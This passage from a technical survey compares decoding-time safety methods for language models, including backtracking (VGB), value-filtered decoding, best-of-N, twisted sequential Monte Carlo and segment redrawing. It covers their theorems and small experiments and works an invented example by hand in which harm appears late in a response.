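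The accuracy condition limits relative error, so it is strict for prefixes that are unlikely to end safely, where accuracy matters most for safety. An estimate of 0.03 for a true value of 0.01 is off by only 0.02, but it is three times too large. If a prefix can no longer end safely, its estimate must be exactly 0, which a network with a sigmoid output never returns. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that neither small absolute errors nor accuracy averaged over the base model's own text is enough for any efficient method. However, their counterexamples involve good responses that are extremely rare. If 90% of responses are safe, the target distribution is close to the base model's, so average accuracy on text from the base model carries over to text from the target.

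A second theorem requires accuracy only on average over the target distribution, and it doesn't need the final score to be exact. The number of steps rises to order $T^5$, and the guarantee is much weaker. With $T=100$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, responses making up at least 90% of the target's probability are each at most 192,000 times rarer under VGB than under the target. This bound still rules out an error that grows exponentially with length.

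### When the mistake lies far back

Backtracking can greatly reduce the number of draws needed to reach a solution. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) gives an example in which each step reaches a dead end half the time. A method that can return to the last good state needs about 40 draws to complete a 20-step solution, while one that starts over after every dead end succeeds about once in a million attempts.

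Azarmehr and colleagues also prove that with a perfect guide, which in their setting gives the exact expected number of steps to the goal, the fastest method never discards more than the newest state. It never accepts a bad state, so it never has to undo a long stretch. Long deletions are needed only when the guide has errors.

VGB can delete a long passage only one token at a time. Suppose a response starts a harmful explanation, and the estimator rates each of the next 200 tokens at 0.9 before it detects the harm and rates every continuation at 0. VGB then deletes the last token, but the estimates for the tokens before it are still 0.9, so VGB is as likely to write forward again as to delete another token. Getting back to the start of the explanation takes about $200^2=40{,}000$ moves on average. VGB keeps no record of what failed, so it may then choose the harmful opening again if the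 estimator rates it as highly as a safe one.

If the true value is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.9, the estimate is off by a factor of 90. The theorem formally covers an error this large if some safe ending remains, but it gives little assurance because $90^4$ is about 66 million.

Jeon, Vuong and Tao (2026) make the same criticism in *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model*, that VGB cannot correct an early mistake without undoing everything after it. Their version works with masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in any order. It can blank out any token and keep the text on both sides. In a test of repairing faulty bracket strings, it reached near-perfect accuracy in far fewer moves than VGB. The improvement doesn't apply directly to most chatbots, because ordinary left-to-right models don't fill gaps this way.

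### Learning from a delayed signal

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped VGB at the first finished response it reached. This saves time but can bias the distribution, so the theorem no longer strictly applies. For models with large vocabularies, they also compared only 32 sampled candidates per step instead of every token.

One artificial task tests delayed signals. In one version, the response consists of groups of five binary tokens. The first four are random, and the fifth is 1 if their sum is odd and 0 otherwise. A response is correct if every fifth token is 0. The fourth token decides each group's outcome, but a network can't easily predict that outcome until the fifth token appears, because doing so requires learning parity, which is notoriously hard.

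As expected, the trained value networks became accurate at the fifth position of each group long before the fourth. When the network is accurate at the fifth position but not yet at the fourth, a token-by-token sampler gets each group right half the time, so only about one attempt in 1,024 gets all ten groups right. VGB can delete the fifth and fourth tokens and try again. After the earliest training stages, it found correct responses faster than token-by-token sampling, and its advantage grew with response length. However, these tests covered responses of at most 50 tokens, and errors could be detected just one token after they occurred.

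### Brackets, test cases and a missing letter

The second group of experiments used language models. For the Dyck grammar, which consists of correctly nested brackets, the researchers trained a small model on strings in which 80% of the brackets were square. They then gave it the first half of a string with only round brackets, which it completed correctly just 2.8% of the time. They trained a value network on 10,000 of its completions and drew 3,000 new ones with each method:

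| Method | Correct (%) | Different correct completions | Steps per completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 2.8 | 43 | 17 |
| Token-by-token sampling | 58.0 | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 8 candidates at each token | 97.5 | 18 | 136 |
| Sampling among 32 blocks of 8 tokens | 69.3 | 132 | 544 |
| VGB | 93.2 | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4 | 120 | 78 |

Always taking the best candidate gave the most correct completions but very little variety. VGB was almost as accurate and preserved variety. The version of VGB with momentum tends to continue in its current direction, which cuts the number of steps by a factor of five.

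In a second test with 12 prompts, all samplers used the true score at the end. The researchers compared where each method placed opening brackets with where they appear in the base model's correct completions. VGB had lower error than token-by-token sampling on every prompt, averaging 0.25 against 0.39. Adding momentum to VGB removed most of this benefit.

The same test compared VGB with rejection sampling, which needs no value network and gives exactly the right distribution. Rejection sampling took fewer steps than VGB on two of the 12 prompts, including the easiest, where about 6% of base-model completions were correct (276 steps against 315). On the hardest prompt, where under 2% were correct, VGB took 441 steps and rejection sampling took 981. This fits the rough rule that VGB takes fewer steps when fewer than one response in $T$ is acceptable. Here $T$ was 17, which puts the threshold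 at about 6%.

These mistakes were also easy to notice. On one prompt, the first fatal error usually came at position 4, 5, 6 or 8, and the average estimate fell soon afterwards, so VGB rarely had to backtrack far.

In the second task, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. VGB matched the correct distribution of list lengths better than token-by-token sampling did, with an error of 69.8 (standard error about 8) against 92.2 (about 7). The two methods produced almost the same share of distinct test cases, at 37.4% and 37.0%.

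The value network normally read an average of the base model's hidden states over all tokens generated so far. In a side experiment on this task, it read only the latest token's state, and VGB was no longer more accurate than token-by-token sampling. Rohatgi and colleagues suspect that this state mostly reflects recent tokens. The safety probe in value-filtered decoding also reads only the latest token's state, so adding backtracking to that method might help little.

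The last task was to write a 32-token sentence without the letter "e", which the unsteered model managed in 6 of 10,000 attempts. This task used no trained predictor. The score was 0 if an "e" had already appeared, as it would be with a boundary detector, and otherwise $\alpha^{T-t}$, a rough guess at the chance of avoiding the letter in the remaining tokens.

With $\alpha=0.5$, VGB deletes 36% of the time if allowed tokens make up 90% of the base model's next-token probability, and 91% of the time if they make up only 5%. It therefore tends to backtrack out of passages where nearly every natural continuation breaks the rule. Token-by-token sampling has to continue from such passages, and in one published example it produced "hamburgars". GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent over a broad range of $\alpha$. A detector of existing harm could help in the same way when the harm is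 one or two tokens ahead, but it would not detect harm several paragraphs away.

None of these experiments tests safety. In all of them, a program can check the final answer without error, whereas a safety judge makes mistakes. The language-model responses were also at most 32 tokens long. Later work on backtracking has focused on other problems too. Jeon and colleagues tested it on Sudoku puzzles and molecules, and *Beyond the Frontier* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses random backtracking to make reasoning more efficient.

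### Showing text that may still be deleted

Chatbots usually show words as the model writes them, which is hard to combine with VGB. About half its moves are deletions, and it can return to an empty response at any time, so no word is final until the walk stops. A user would see sentences appear and disappear, and could read a dangerous instruction before VGB deleted it.

If the operator hides the text until it is finished, rejection sampling usually takes less computation. Alternatively, the software could withhold only the latest 50 tokens and treat everything earlier as final. It could correct mistakes within those 50 tokens, but not replace an opening that leads to harm several paragraphs later.

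## One case of late harm worked through with each method

The following example is invented and small enough to calculate by hand. A user asks about the chemistry of cleaning products. The base model opens with A, a friendly explanation, or B, a list of precautions, each with probability 0.5. It then writes the rest of the response in one step, and a judge can score the response only when it is finished. The probability that the rest contains instructions for making a toxic gas is 0.4 after A and 0.02 after B. Both openings are harmless by themselves, and the judge makes no mistakes.

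The value of A is therefore 0.6 and the value of B is 0.98. Without steering, the share of safe responses is

$$0.5\times0.6+0.5\times0.98=0.79.$$

Safe responses that open with A make up 0.3 of all responses, so A opens 0.3/0.79 = 38% of the safe ones. The target distribution contains only safe responses and keeps that proportion.

The prefix score available for steering is misleading. It is 0.95 for A and 0.85 for B, perhaps because the scorer learned to give higher scores to a friendly tone.

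### Steering only the opening

Greedy reward-guided decoding, as in ARGS, picks the candidate with the best combination of probability and score. The two probabilities are equal here, so the method always picks A, which has the better score. Only 60% of the resulting responses are safe, compared with 79% without steering.

Greedy choice by the exact value always picks B, and 98% of the resulting responses are safe. But it never picks A, although most responses that open with A are harmless. The total variation distance from the target distribution is 0.38, even though the forecasts are perfect.

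Sampling the opening in proportion to its probability times its score, as FUDGE does, has a smaller effect. The misleading score raises the share of A from 50% to 53%, which leaves 78% of responses safe. Exact values lower the share to 38%, but still only 84% of responses are safe. This rule gives the right share of A only if steering also excludes the harmful endings, but here the base model writes the ending without steering.

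Value-filtered decoding removes every opening that scores below a threshold. With exact values, a threshold just above 0.6 removes A and makes 98% of responses safe, but it also changes the 38% of safe responses that would have opened with A. Einbinder and colleagues' bound on false interventions at this threshold is (0.6/0.4) × (0.21/0.79) = 40%, close to the actual 38%.

With the misleading score, any threshold up to 0.85 keeps both openings. A threshold between 0.85 and 0.95 removes B, and safety falls to 60%. Calibrating the filter to allow at most 5% false interventions would rule out that range, because B opens 62% of safe responses, so the filter would meet its guarantee but prevent no harm.

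### Waiting for the finished text

Best-of-4 draws four complete responses and returns a safe one if there is any. It fails only if all four are harmful, which happens with probability

$$0.21^4\approx0.002.$$

If the software picks at random among the safe drafts, 38% of its safe responses open with A, which is the correct share. Rejection sampling draws responses until one passes, so it takes 1/0.79 = 1.27 drafts on average and always returns a safe response.

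Best-of-4 also stays closer to the base model than greedy choice by exact value does. Its KL divergence from the base model is 0.22, compared with ln 2 = 0.69 for always picking B. Many papers calculate this divergence as $\ln N-(N-1)/N$, which gives 0.64 for four drafts. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound. It overstates the divergence most when a few outcomes have much of the probability, as in this example.

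### How the last weight corrects a misleading score

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo writes several drafts (particles) in parallel and resamples them according to their prefix scores. With a very large number of particles and the misleading score, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Half the particles open with A and half with B. Their weights are 0.95 and 0.85.
2. After resampling, A's share is 0.475/(0.475 + 0.425) = 52.8%.
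3. The base model writes the endings. Safe responses with opening A now make up 0.528 × 0.6 = 31.7% of the particles, and those with opening B make up 0.472 × 0.98 = 46.3%.
4. The last weight is the true score divided by the earlier prefix score. That is 1/0.95 = 1.05 for a safe A, 1/0.85 = 1.18 for a safe B, and 0 for anything harmful.
5. The weighted totals are 0.333 for A and 0.544 for B, so the software returns A with probability 0.333/0.877 = 38%.

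The misleading score has cancelled out. Without the last weights, A's share would have been 41%. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), which applies the method to writing sentences for language learners, states the general rule that a better prefix score reduces the variance of the weights without changing the target.

Four particles are too few for the correction to work fully. With four, 41% of the safe results open with A, and all four particles end in harm in 0.5% of runs, more than twice the rate for best-of-4. This happens because resampling sometimes drops the drafts that open with B by chance and replaces them with copies of drafts that open with A. Using exact values lowers the failure rate only to 0.3%, which is still higher than without resampling.

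Resampling helps mainly when later steps can concentrate on promising drafts, and this example has just one later step. The tutorial *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) describes a common rule of resampling only when the effective sample size falls below half the number of particles, which here is 2. Weights of 0.95 and 0.85 are so similar that the effective sample size stays above 3.9, so the software would never resample and the result would be the same as for best-of-4.

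Another option is to use the scores when drawing the openings. With exact values, each particle then opens with A with probability 0.38, all first weights are equal, and all four particles end in harm in only 0.07% of runs. Golowich and colleagues prove that this advantage can grow with length, because even with exact values, ordinary sequential Monte Carlo can need a number of particles that grows at least with the square root of the number of steps, while one particle is enough if the scores are used in drawing each step.

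### A trap

This example reuses the misleading case from earlier for two particles, with the labels swapped. A always ends in harm and B never does, but A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.1. The base model is safe half the time. Greedy choice always picks A, so it always fails. A value filter with any threshold between the two scores keeps only A, so it always fails too.

Best-of-4 fails only when all four drafts open with A, which happens in 1 run in 16, or 6.25%. Beirami and colleagues use the same case, in which one of two equally likely outcomes is bad and each extra draft halves the failure rate.

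The result of sequential Monte Carlo with four particles depends on how many of the four first drafts open with A. If two do, the weights are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, so each of the four copies has a 1.8/2.0 = 90% chance of opening with A, and all four do with probability 0.9⁴ = 65.6%.

| First drafts that open with A | Share of runs (%) | Chance that a given copy is A (%) | Chance that all four copies are A (%) |
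|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 25 | 75 | 31.6 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 90 | 65.6 |
| 3 | 25 | 96.4 | 86.5 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 100 | 100 |

Weighting the last column by the second gives 60.4%. In these runs every particle ends in harm, so there is no safe draft left to give a higher final weight.

The estimated share of safe responses is still correct on average. In the row with two As, the first weights average 0.5. Each copy is a B with probability 0.1, and a B gets a last weight of 1/0.1 = 10, so the last weights average 1 over many runs. The product is 0.5, which is the share of first drafts that opened with B. The scores cancel in the same way in every row, so the overall average is the true value, 0.5. But the estimate is 0 in 60.4% of runs and averages 1.26 in the others, so an estimate of 0 from one run does not prove that the base model cannot produce a safe response.

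### What helps against the trap

The failure rate drops to 14% if resampling happens only when the effective sample size is below 2. With these scores, the effective sample size falls that low only when exactly one first draft opens with A.

The software can also use systematic resampling, which is less random. One random number sets four evenly spaced draws, so a draft that should get three copies on average gets exactly three. If the software resamples every time, this method lowers the failure rate only from 60% to 53%. Combining it with the rule on effective sample size lowers the rate to 6.25%, the same as best-of-4. But with scores of 0.99 and 0.01, the same combination fails in 28% of runs.

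Using the score to draw the openings makes the problem worse here, although it helped a lot when the values were exact. Each particle opens with A with probability 0.9, so all four open with A in 66% of runs.

More particles help, but slowly. If the software always resamples with independent draws, eight particles fail in 43% of runs and sixteen in 21%, while best-of-16 fails once in 65,536. Golowich and colleagues prove a general bound on the total variation distance between the output and the target distribution:

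$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{N}}\left(T+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sqrt{\chi^2_t}\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of particles, $T$ is the number of steps, and $C$ is the largest factor by which one step can raise the value. $\chi^2_t$ measures how far the distribution of prefixes under the scores is from the correct one. The trap has $T=2$, $C=2$ and $\chi^2_1=9$, so the bound guarantees a distance of at most 0.1 only with at least 5,000 particles. The first version of the example has $C=1.67$ and $\chi^2_1=0.09$, so about 880 particles give the same guarantee. In practice, far fewer are enough in both cases, but the trap is harder, as the bound implies.

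Looking ahead helps more than adding particles. Giannone and colleagues also tested a version of their sampler that extends each particle by one trial step before resampling, multiplies the particle's weight by the score of the extended text, and then discards the extension. In the trap, the trial step reaches the ending, so every A gets a weight of 0, and the method fails only if all four first drafts open with A. If the harm came two steps later, the trial step would not reach it.

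The trap is a worst case, and prefix scores are often more useful than they are there. Golowich and colleagues found that sequential Monte Carlo with 32 particles was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on most MATH500 problems. They also found that sharper scores often produced more correct answers even when they fitted the target distribution less well. Producing good outputs and matching the target are also different goals in the first version of the example, where greedy choice by exact value is 98% safe but far from the target.

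### Redrawing the ending or deleting the opening

Segment redrawing, as in CARDS, keeps each piece of text that passes and redraws only the next one. If both openings pass in the first version of the example, the software redraws the ending until it is safe. Every response is safe, but 50% open with A instead of 38%, because the software retries the ending after a difficult opening instead of replacing the opening.

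In the trap, A passes easily but has no safe ending. Li and colleagues' published algorithm has no limit on redraws. If its acceptance rule is strict, it runs forever, and if the rule allows low scores, it eventually accepts a harmful ending. STARS accepts a harmful ending after 20 attempts. Starting again from the prompt would take two drafts on average.

A method that backtracks can recover after choosing A. VGB, which appends or deletes text at random, goes to A nine times out of ten because of the misleading score. Every ending after A has a true score of 0, so VGB can only delete A and return to the empty response. When it reaches B, it usually finishes. The result is always safe, but VGB visits A about ten times on average before it finishes. If it has to sample several endings on each visit to find out that none is safe, it takes more computation than rejection sampling.

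In the first version, VGB also returns only safe responses. If the walk runs for long enough, 38% of them open with A, despite the misleading score. If the software stops at the first finished response, as Rohatgi and colleagues did in their experiments, 45% do. With exact values, stopping early would cause no bias in this example.

### The methods compared

In the table, we assume a reliable judge for finished text. $N$ is the number of drafts, $T$ the number of tokens and $V_0$ the share of base-model responses that are safe.

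| Method | Source of bias | Source of variance | Failure when harm comes late | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy reward-guided decoding | Wrong prefix scores; always taking the best candidate, even with exact values | None between runs, but retraining the scorer can change the choice | Picks an overrated opening every time and cannot undo it | One draft, with a score for each candidate token |
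| Value-filtered decoding | Estimates on the wrong side of the threshold; removal of risky openings that could end safely | Random draws in a single draft | Keeps a dangerous opening that scores above the threshold | One draft, with a score for each token drawn |
| Rejection sampling and best-of-N | None for rejection sampling; for best-of-N, runs without a safe draft | Which drafts the model happens to write | Finds no safe draft if nearly all responses are harmful | $1/V_0$ drafts on average, or $N$ drafts; the user must wait |
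| Segment redrawing | Accepted segments stay, however rarely they lead to a safe ending | Random draws; number of attempts per segment | Gets stuck after an opening with no safe ending | Often less than best-of-N, but unlimited when stuck |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Too few particles; disappears as $N$ grows | Random draws and resampling | Copies an overrated opening until no safe draft is left | $N$ drafts in parallel, with repeated scoring |
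| Backtracking (VGB) | Stopping the walk too early | Random path and length of the walk | Returns to the same overrated opening; slow to undo early mistakes | At least about $T^2$ steps in sequence; the user must wait |
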